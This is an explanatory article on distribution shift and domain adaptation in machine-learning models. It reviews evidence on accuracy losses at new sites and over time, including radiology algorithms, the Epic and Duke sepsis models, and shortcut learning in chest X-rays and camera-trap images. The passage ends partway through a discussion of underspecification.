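# Domain adaptation in deployed machine-learning models, and how rare universal models are

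## What do domain, shift and universal model mean?

Domain adaptation is the practice of changing a machine-learning model so that it works in a setting other than the one its training data came from. A hospital may need it after buying a tumour detector trained on another hospital's slides, and a camera company may need it to sell its recognition software for other makers' cameras. The need arises because training fits a model to examples from particular places, devices and years. An algorithm adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the known answers for those examples. A universal model would not need adaptation. With one fixed set of weights, it would perform near the best available level in every setting where people do the task.

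### The assumption behind a test score

Developers usually judge a model by counting its errors on held-out data, the part of their collection that they set aside before training. This method assumes that the training examples and the examples met in use are independent draws from the same probability distribution P(x, y), where x is an input such as an image and y is the right answer. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes this as the fundamental assumption of most machine learning.

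Under that assumption, a test score supports a precise conclusion. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out cases right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or a little under one percentage point, so its long-run accuracy on further draws from P very probably lies between 88% and 92%. A larger test set narrows the range, but the range applies only to P. If the clinic across town produces pairs from some other distribution Q, the 90% score doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy there, however many cases the developers tested. According to *When Training and Test Sets Are Different* (Storkey, 2009), textbook methods assume either that the two domains match or that a mismatch makes no difference. That assumption often fails in medical imaging, according to *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020).

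*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, gives each domain d its own fixed distribution P_d. A single hospital, wildlife camera or product reviewer is a domain. The training data are a mixture of domains, P_train = Σ q_d P_d, where q_d is the share of domain d, and the data met in use are a mixture with different shares. If the two mixtures have no domain in common, the model must work on domains it was not trained on, which is called domain generalisation. If the training data include every domain met in use and only the shares differ, *WILDS* calls the change subpopulation shift.

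A change in each domain's share of the test data can by itself change a model's score a lot. In *WILDS*, a model that classifies land use from satellite images is right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, though both regions supplied training images. The model would score about 53% on a test set with nine American images for every African one, and about 35% if those shares were reversed.

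*Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* (Orouji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a domain more narrowly, as the measured features and the distribution of inputs. The labels and the rule that links them to inputs make up the "task". Under this definition, a hospital that grades tumours by its own criteria presents a new task, not a new domain. The wider definition suits deployment better, because a model installed at a new site has to handle both that site's inputs and its grading practices.

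### Which part of the distribution moves

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y∣x) = P(y) · P(x∣y)

Researchers classify a distribution shift by which of four quantities changes. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y) is how often each answer occurs. P(y∣x) is the probability of each answer for a given input, and P(x∣y) is the probability of each input for a given answer.

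| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y∣x) | A smoking ban alters how much people smoke, but not the cancer risk of a person with given habits |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x∣y) | Spam becomes a larger share of all mail, while spam and ordinary mail each read as before |
| Concept shift | P(y∣x) | often P(x) | A shop stops counting four-star reviews as positive |

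The smoking and spam examples come from Storkey. Under covariate shift, a model that has learned P(y∣x) correctly needs no change, because one person's risk does not depend on how many other people smoke. Covariate shift can cause errors when the model is only approximately right. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data may be far off in the region where the new cases fall. Giving more weight to training cases from that region (importance weighting) then improves the fit. González and colleagues note that errors can also arise when kinds of input that were rare in training become common afterwards.

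Label shift is less innocent than it looks. By Bayes' rule P(y∣x) = P(x∣y)P(y)/P(x), so when the frequency of the answers moves, the right probability for a given input moves too, even though each class looks exactly as it did. The changes in frequency can be extreme. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports 36 malignant cases out of 78 in the test set from Duke, where the model originated, against 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, from iCAD. (The patients' ages differed as well, so this is not label shift in pure form.)

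In the review example, the reviews stay the same and only the line between positive and negative moves, so unlabelled data cannot reveal the shift. González and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest kind for any model that learns from examples, because someone has to supply the new rule from outside, possibly as new labelled examples. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) considered it impossible at the time to solve problems where P(x) and P(y∣x) change together.

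These definitions overlap, and the data may not show which one applies. Suppose a blood reading is evenly spread between 1 and 2 in healthy people and between 3 and 4 in sick people. If more people fall ill, P(y) changes and P(x∣y) does not, so this is label shift. It is also covariate shift, because P(x) changes and P(y∣x) does not: a reading of 3.5 still means illness. González and colleagues use a case of this form to show the ambiguity, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two.

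Knowing whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input can help distinguish types of shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term covariate shift for the first case and label shift for the second. In an example from Castro and colleagues, the direction depends on how a photograph of a skin lesion is labelled. If the label is a biopsy result, it records the disease that gave the lesion its appearance, so the label causes the image. If the label is a doctor's verdict of "suspicious" based on the photograph, the image causes the label, because editing the photograph could change the verdict. Real deployments often mix the types, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow an assumption for common adaptation tasks.

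### Ranking, calibration and threshold

Label shift can make a medical test's alarms less reliable even if the test itself doesn't change. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients) and 90% specificity (it raises no alarm for 90% of healthy ones). Among 1,000 patients of whom 10% are ill, it raises 90 correct alarms for the 100 ill patients and 90 false ones for the 900 healthy patients, so half its alarms are correct. Among 1,000 patients of whom 1% are ill, the same test raises 9 correct alarms for the 10 ill patients and 99 false ones for the 990 healthy patients, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

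*Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* gives the general formula. With sensitivity a, specificity b and prevalence φ (the share of patients who are ill), the share of alarms that are right is

aφ / (aφ + (1 − b)(1 − φ))

The test's overall accuracy in this example is 90% in both places, so a buyer who compared only accuracy could not distinguish a test whose alarms are worth attention from one whose alarms are wrong eleven times in twelve. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, which holds only if ill patients look the same in both, and healthy patients do too. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the two measures as stable for practical purposes but says that population and study design can shift them.

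Most classifiers output a score rather than a bare yes or no, and the example separates three properties of that score.

Ranking is the ability to score ill patients above healthy ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC compares one positive with one negative at a time, so it does not depend on how many there are of each, and pure label shift does not change it.

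A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 are ill. Label shift breaks calibration. When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the odds of illness before any test fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of eleven. Every score then needs to be converted to odds, divided by eleven and converted back to a probability. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.083, the same 8% as before.

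The threshold is the score at which the system raises an alarm. If a clinic wants to recall everyone whose risk exceeds 50% and leaves the scores uncorrected, it has to raise the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.92, but it does not need to change the model. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) tested 30 medical classification tasks and found that ignoring a change in prevalence can severely harm calibration, threshold choice and performance assessment. It also adjusted a trained classifier using a prevalence estimated from unlabelled data, so the target site needed no new annotation.

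A loss of ranking is worse, because rescaling the scores does not restore it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a classifier of gut images had an AUROC of 0.994 when the images were split randomly into training and test sets, but 0.723 when the test images differed from the training images in resolution. The average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy also grew, from about 0.015 to 0.17. Rescaling the outputs with some data from the new resolution cut that gap to 0.036 but left AUROC at 0.723, so the classifier was no better at telling the two classes apart.

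### Pretraining, backbones, zero-shot use and fine-tuning

Few developers now train a vision model from scratch. Most start with a large network that has been pretrained, meaning trained on broad data rather than for a particular customer's task. The classic dataset for this is ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs sorted into a thousand categories. Other methods need no hand-made categories. The network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, or to match images with their web captions. After pretraining, the network already responds to edges, textures, shapes and objects.

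The pretrained backbone is the part of the network that people reuse. It turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a much smaller component called a head turns the features into an answer. ResNet-50, the ImageNet-trained network behind the endoscopy classifier above, produces 2,048 features per image. A head that sorts those into two classes needs about 4,000 weights, while the backbone has more than 20 million. Because the head is so much smaller, a site with a few hundred labelled images can still build a useful classifier.

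Zero-shot use means applying a model to a task or dataset without training it on any examples from that task or dataset. For instance, a network trained to match images with captions can be used to classify images. The user writes each candidate class as a short phrase, and the system picks the phrase whose features are closest to those of the image. If the model was pretrained on billions of web images, that data may well have included similar pictures, so a good zero-shot score does not by itself prove that the model generalises to an unseen domain.

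Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained weights on data for one task or domain. It can change all the weights or only a small fraction of them. Two hospitals that fine-tune the same pretrained weights on their own images end up with different models, so testing one doesn't establish how well the other performs. Fine-tuning is one form of domain adaptation. Others include moving a decision threshold and aligning source and target data without using target labels.

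### Three grades of universality

People use "universal" for claims of very different strength. The strongest is that the same weights work in every domain. One can test this by freezing the model, including its threshold, and running it on each domain. Only a model that passes is universal in the strict sense. A clinic that has to reset the alarm threshold has already adapted the system, though with little effort.

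A weaker claim is that the same backbone works everywhere after a small local adjustment, such as a new head, a reset threshold or light fine-tuning. Each site then needs some data of its own, and usually some labels, so the claim means little without the number of labels required.

The weakest claim is that only the training procedure carries over. Each site trains its own model on its own data, with a shared architecture and set of training choices but no shared weights. Heavy fine-tuning on tens of thousands of local labels falls between this claim and the same-backbone claim, and in such cases the number of labels is more informative than which name is used.

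A claim about universal models can therefore be true at one grade and false at another. The endoscopy study used one pipeline, with one pretrained backbone, for images of the larynx and the gut. On gut images, the pipeline worked almost perfectly when the training and test images had the same mix of resolutions, but its ranking performance collapsed when they did not. The same set of images therefore provides decent evidence for a reusable backbone and strong evidence against reusable weights.

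"Near the best available level" also needs a named comparison. A specialist model, trained for the same task on data from the new domain and tested on the same cases, is a fairer comparison than the general model's score on its original domain, since the new domain may be harder or easier. Suppose a general model scores 85% at a new site. If the local specialist scores 86%, adaptation would improve almost nothing. If the specialist scores 97%, the general model makes five times as many errors, even if its accuracy is no lower than it was on its original domain. The comparison also has to hold in each domain, because the average over many sites can be excellent even when the result at one of them is as bad as the result for Africa in the satellite example.

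## How often do deployed models lose accuracy?

Nobody keeps a register of deployed models and how well they work, so estimates of how often accuracy falls come from studies that tested the same model on data from its original source and on data from another place or a later time. Many of these studies are in medicine, because hospitals record patient outcomes, which researchers can compare with a model's output. Researchers call a test external validation when the new data come from an institution that supplied no training data.

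### Radiology algorithms at new hospitals

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, examined how often radiology algorithms perform worse on external data. They searched PubMed for peer-reviewed papers, published between January 2015 and April 2021, on deep-learning algorithms that diagnose disease from images, and kept those that included an external test. This left 83 studies of 86 algorithms. Of the 86, 70 (81%) scored lower on external data than on internal data. The score fell by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 42 algorithms (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). If the score is an AUROC, for example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 means that the algorithm ranks a sick patient below a healthy one twice as often as before.

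The 81% figure counts any decrease, however small. Even if all 86 algorithms worked equally well in both places, about 43 would have scored lower on the second test by chance. The actual number, 70, is nearly six standard deviations above that, which is too many to attribute to chance. But the size of the loss matters more to a hospital than whether there was one, and 44 of the 86 algorithms lost less than 0.05 or nothing. Yu and colleagues found no features of the studies that were associated with a larger loss, so a reader of the original papers would have had little basis for predicting which algorithms would stay accurate.

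Some of the recorded loss comes from inflated original scores rather than distribution shift. The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* points to overfitting, since many studies report accuracy on data also used to develop the algorithm. Even a properly held-out test set overstates a model's accuracy if the developers use it to choose among candidates. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 85%, scores them on 200 held-out images and publishes the best. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so if the versions err independently, the best score will be about 90%. At the next hospital the model will get 85% right even without a shift, and a reviewer will record a loss of 0.05. Real versions share many of their errors, which shrinks the effect, but nobody can say how much of the loss in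 the 86 algorithms arose this way.

Later reviews also find that models lose accuracy, but with less evidence. For *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) searched for studies from January 2022 to June 2025 that tested a diagnostic model for CT or MRI scans both internally and externally, and found only six. The median loss in AUROC was about 0.03. A prostate-cancer detector fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and a classifier of chest scans from 0.91 to 0.90. The review describes external performance as consistently lower, but specificity rose in two of the six studies in its table.

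The sharpest fall in that review was for software that detects broken neck bones on CT. Its sensitivity barely changed (85% on internal test data, 86% on a group of older trauma patients), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 patients without a fracture. A single AUROC can fail to show a change like this, which would matter a great deal to the people reading the scans. The study was small, with 50 fracture cases and 50 others, so the size of the fall is uncertain. In another of the six, on multiple sclerosis lesions, the external AUROC was 0.836 for a network trained without synthetic lesions and 0.933 for one trained with them, so how much accuracy a model loses can depend on how it was trained as well as where it is used.

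*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, a meta-analysis, found a gap of the same order, with a pooled AUROC of 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones. The internal figure comes from 15 studies and the external one from 8, and the two sets of algorithms differ. Sensitivity was six points lower in the external group and specificity two points higher. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the typical radiology algorithm losing a few hundredths of AUROC at a new site and a sizeable minority losing far more.

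### The Epic sepsis model, version 1

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic sepsis model, and several groups have measured its performance there. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of more than 325 million patients, supplies hospitals with models that estimate risks from those records. The sepsis model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and a score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert.

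Version 1 appeared in 2018. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe it as a penalised regression with static coefficients. In such a model, each item in a patient's record counts towards the risk by a fixed amount that is the same at every hospital. Its deployment was therefore a very large test of the strongest grade of universality, in which a model uses the same weights everywhere.

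Epic's sepsis model did badly in outside studies. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, but Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three outside studies covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients and got 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). In one of those studies, at the University of Michigan, the AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model identified 33% of the septic patients, and 12% of its alarms were correct, or about seven false alarms for each true one.

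Another of the three studies evaluated the model at nine hospitals in one network. All nine used the same coefficients, but the AUROC ranged from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.72. An average of 0.65 is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will perform at a particular hospital.

Distribution shift is only part of the reason. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name three possible contributing factors: limited generalisability, non-clinical outcome labels, and the use of antibiotics as a predictor. The last is a kind of shortcut. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order adds little information. A model with such a fault can do well in its maker's tests but be of little use even in the hospital that supplied the training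 data.

Patel and colleagues compared Epic's other tools in the same way, and the losses differ widely.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
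| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The deterioration index performed almost as well at new sites on average, though its results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. One company sold several models to the same kind of customer, and only some of those models kept their accuracy.

The choice of patients can exaggerate a loss of accuracy, as with the end-of-life model. One of its three outside studies covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUROC of 0.82. The other two covered only cancer patients, 1,283 and 871 of them, and found 0.73 and 0.71. Telling gravely ill people from fairly healthy ones is easier than ranking people who are all gravely ill, so the AUROC drops in a cancer ward even if the model gives each patient the same score as before. The pooled figure of 0.76 gives the two small cancer groups a lot of weight. Even 0.82 is below the 0.89 that Epic reported,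 so the choice of patients doesn't explain the whole loss.

### Version 2, tuned at each site

In 2022, Epic released a second version that replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also revised the predictors, used a standard clinical definition of sepsis as the outcome to predict, and let each customer adjust the model to its own past records.

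Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at four health systems after it had gone live, using 227,091 patient encounters between 2023 and 2025. Every site had first tuned the model on its own patients. The sites had not chosen a common threshold, so the researchers calculated the score at which the model would detect 60% of septic patients at each site.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
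| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for want of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The model ranks patients well at every site, matching or beating the 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own tests everywhere except Michigan, which falls just below. But Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of septic patients at Michigan, where catching 60% required a threshold of 14. Even after local tuning, the same score meant different things at the two hospitals, so a buyer who copied another customer's threshold could have missed many cases even if the model ranked patients well.

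Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients arrive than sepsis that develops during their stay. The two sites where the model performed worse were specialist referral centres, with sicker patients, longer stays and fewer cases that began in the emergency department. If this explanation is right, the AUROC varied partly because the task was harder at some hospitals.

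The excluded cases in the table's last row also matter for this comparison because the AUROC of 0.82 doesn't cover them. Epic advises customers to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the analysis left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up nearly a third of all septic encounters at Michigan.

In a live test, unlike a laboratory test, an alert can also make itself more likely to be counted as correct. This study's definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, requires that someone ordered a body-fluid culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues consider a large distortion unlikely because they found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, and all four sites had already been using alerts from version 1.

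Comparing the old AUROC of 0.65 with the new 0.82 to 0.92 overstates the gain from local tuning. The older studies mostly followed patients admitted to hospital, while the newer one also counted people who visited the emergency department and went home, who are easy to rank as low-risk. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. A fair comparison tests both versions on the same patients. Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in the background at their four sites, and version 2 scored higher at all of them, although version 1's scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and reached the top of Epic's original range at its best site.

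That comparison still cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of redesign, because every site had tuned version 2 and none ran the untuned base model. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned model on 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals around Boston in their preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Its per-patient AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned models. This suggests that much of the gain came from the new algorithm, predictors and labels, and would have occurred without any local data. However, the study covers one health system with its own patient population, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would have improved the result.

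The untuned model did worse in Tuttle and colleagues' second analysis, in which they judged its predictions hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Its AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The usual method instead takes each patient's highest score, from the eight hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis and from the whole stay if not. The median stay was 6.8 days with sepsis and 4.7 hours without it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm.

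Tuned versions do better on analyses of this kind. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues report between 0.75 and 0.85 for twelve hours. Local tuning may therefore help the model predict when a patient will become septic, even if it adds little to predicting who will. But the methods differ. Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour of the stay, so a model does not score higher for predicting more risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common. Only a trial of tuned and untuned versions on the same patients would settle whether tuning improves the timing of predictions.

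The definition of a disease can change a model's measured accuracy nearly as much as a change of hospital. Dutta and colleagues tested the same predictions, for 198,494 encounters, against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, 0.94 under the rule American hospitals use to report quality of care, and 0.85 under the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. This spread of 0.09 is nearly as wide as the gap between Michigan and MetroHealth. If a vendor and a customer use different definitions, they can report a loss of accuracy even when the patients haven't changed.

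Version 2 also differs between Mass General Brigham and Tufts. Epic fixed the type of model, its inputs and its training settings, and the hospitals trained it on about 250,000 of their own encounters. Its success there supports the weakest grade of universality, in which a training procedure works across sites. According to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

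### A sepsis model that moved without loss

Sepsis Watch, a rival model built at Duke University in North Carolina, has a much better record. Its developers trained a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences of measurements, on records from October 2014 to December 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. At Duke it had been 0.882 on the original test data and 0.943 on later patients, according to the study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*.

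The model was probably not retrained in Ohio. The preprint describes no retraining or tuning, and it mentions the staff and computing that local tuning requires as a burden of Epic's second version, but it does not explicitly state that the weights stayed fixed.

The threshold also seems to have carried over between the Ohio sites. At a score of 0.6, the model caught between 82% and 91% of septic patients at the four departments, and at 0.9 it caught between 52% and 58%. Although sensitivity held steady, the share of alarms that were correct varied because of the prevalence effect described in section one. At 0.6, about 20% of alarms were correct at the largest department, where 3.8% of encounters involved sepsis, but only 13% were correct at a small standalone department, where 1.1% of encounters did.

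Several things made this an easier test than Epic's. All four departments belong to one health system. The study covered only the first 36 hours of an emergency visit, and Epic's model also does best in the emergency department, where its eight-hour predictions had an AUROC of 0.90 in the Massachusetts study, compared with 0.76 in intensive care. The Duke team used its own definition of sepsis, based on measurements such as heart rate, temperature and blood tests, and the model's inputs also include vital signs and blood tests. Most of the researchers worked at Duke, so the test was external but not independent. The results don't show that Sepsis Watch is the better product, but they do show that a fixed clinical model can maintain its ranking accuracy in a different state, a different type of hospital and a later period that included the pandemic.

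### Models that stay put while time passes

A model's domain can also change while the model is used in the same place, if conditions there change. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reported a decline in model quality in 91% of the cases examined, though this figure needs some explanation.

The study used 32 datasets with several years of dated records. Fifteen covered flight delays at American airports, eleven covered next-day closing share prices, four covered waiting times at outpatient clinics, and two covered the weather in Basel. The study trained four standard types of model on each dataset, for a total of 128 pairs of model and dataset: a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network.

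No model was in real use. Vela and colleagues simulated deployment by picking a random date t₀, training on the year of data that ended there, and then testing the frozen model on data from dT days later. For each trial they divided the later error by the error at the time of training:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as when it was new, and a ratio of 2 means its MSE has doubled. The researchers ran 20,000 such trials with random dates and ages, and plotted the median and quartiles of the ratio against the model's age.

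Some models got worse slowly, some worked well for a year and then failed abruptly, and for some the typical error hardly changed while the worst errors grew. On the same weather data, the neural network began to fail after about a year while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout, so drift in the data alone cannot explain the failure. Training on three months of weather data instead of twelve produced errors that rose and fell with the seasons.

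Vela and colleagues included only model-dataset pairs that predicted well at the start and only datasets without sudden jumps, so the decline did not come from obvious shocks such as a pandemic. But the paper gives no numerical cut-off for degradation, so the 91% could include many small losses. The choice of error measure may also have enlarged some of the losses. If a share price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, its squared error quadruples. Random forests have an added problem with rising prices, because they average outcomes from their training data and so can't predict a price higher than any in that data. And 26 of the 32 datasets come from two industries, so the 128 results are far from independent.

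The sepsis studies give a different impression of ageing. Dutta and colleagues measured their model's accuracy weekly from March to August 2024, nine to fifteen months after its training data ended, and detected no drift. Sepsis Watch was applied to the patients in Ohio four to six years after its training data ended. Both sets of results can be right, because a drift in the general level of the predictions affects squared error but not AUROC. The 91% may not apply to large vision or language models, which Vela and colleagues did not test.

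### Cameras, satellites and program code

Some of the best-known measurements come from WILDS, the collection of ten datasets described in section one. Koh and colleagues trained standard networks on some domains, then tested them on both those domains and new ones. A network that detects tumour tissue in microscope images was about 93% accurate on new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, and about 70% accurate on images from another hospital. For wildlife cameras, a score that weights rare and common species equally fell from 47 to 31 (out of 100) at new camera locations. The accuracy of a code-completion model fell less, from about 75% to 68% on unfamiliar projects.

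These figures are dated because they come from networks that predate today's large pretrained models. Koh and colleagues wanted a benchmark for testing remedies, so they chose datasets where the loss was substantial and passed over others where a change of domain made little difference. The ten datasets show that large losses occur in ordinary applications, but not how often shift does harm or how large the usual loss is.

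### Which models get tested

The medical counts have a similar selection problem. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019, covers 535 articles, only 77 (14%) of which included an external test. Suleman and colleagues discarded 211 of the 318 records they screened for lacking an external test. The 86 algorithms that Yu and colleagues counted are thus the ones whose authors had the data and the willingness to test them elsewhere and then published the result.

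It isn't clear which way this biases the figures. Developers have reason to publish successes and drop models that fail at a second hospital, which would make the published losses too small. But independent researchers may choose to examine popular products they already distrust, which would make the losses too large. The first outside studies of Epic's sepsis model may be an example. Hospitals with the staff to run a validation also tend to be large teaching hospitals, where version 2 of the model performed worse.

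Published algorithms are also a different population from deployed ones. Suleman and colleagues cite a count of 691 medical devices with machine learning that the FDA had cleared by late 2023, most of them for radiology. Yet none of the six studies in their review followed a model in live clinical use. According to Wong and colleagues, many health systems introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Even the study of version 2, one of the largest of its kind, covered only nine of the 731 hospitals where that model was running.

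## Why do models fail outside their training domain?

Validation studies measure how much accuracy a model loses at a new site, but they can rarely identify the cause, because two hospitals differ in patients, equipment and working habits all at once. Controlled experiments have isolated several causes. Anyone with a failing model needs to know which one is responsible, because more training data helps with only some of them.

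### Shortcuts in X-rays and wildlife photographs

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

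A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score is higher because AUROC measures how often a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, and nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the pooled test set match a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a negative case from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly by recognising only the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

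A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of NIH images, most regions of the picture were each enough for a confident identification.

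This doesn't prove that the pneumonia detector used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues tested for it with five datasets. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC on new X-rays from both | AUROC in Indiana |
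|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on images from the training hospitals and the more its performance dropped on images from Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the drop nearly disappeared, although the images still contained marks that identified their hospital. Being able to recognise the source of an image does harm only if the source also predicts the diagnosis. Indiana supplied just 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are uncertain by nearly 0.1 either way, but in all four unbalanced sets the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is larger than chance would explain.

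Besides the hospital, a classifier can use the direction from which an X-ray was taken as a cue, which can act as a confounder because staff often use a different view for patients too ill to stand. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) found that training a classifier to ignore the view improved its results at outside hospitals.

A photograph's background can play the same role. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, show a commercial recognition program that identifies a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence but fails to find a cow on a beach. For a controlled test, they used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from other days at those locations and on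 images from nine new locations in the same region. The animals were the same 15 species or groups, in similar overall proportions. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones.

When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, error rates halved, to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. The remaining gap may come from the bit of background left in the crop, or from differences in lighting, camera angle and flash, which cropping doesn't remove. Pose may also matter, since one of the failures they illustrate is a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a change of location increases errors, but weaker evidence that this happens because models rely on the background.

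Detecting animals transferred to new locations better than identifying them did. A detector's score fell only from about 77 to 71 out of 100 at new locations. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) later combined a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small set of local labels in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*.

### Models that tie at home and differ elsewhere

In the unbalanced hospital data, a network that ignored which hospital each example came from would have scored lower on the training domain, so ordinary training favoured the shortcut. But training can also produce a fragile model when a more robust one would have scored just as well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally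 good scores on held-out data from the training domain.

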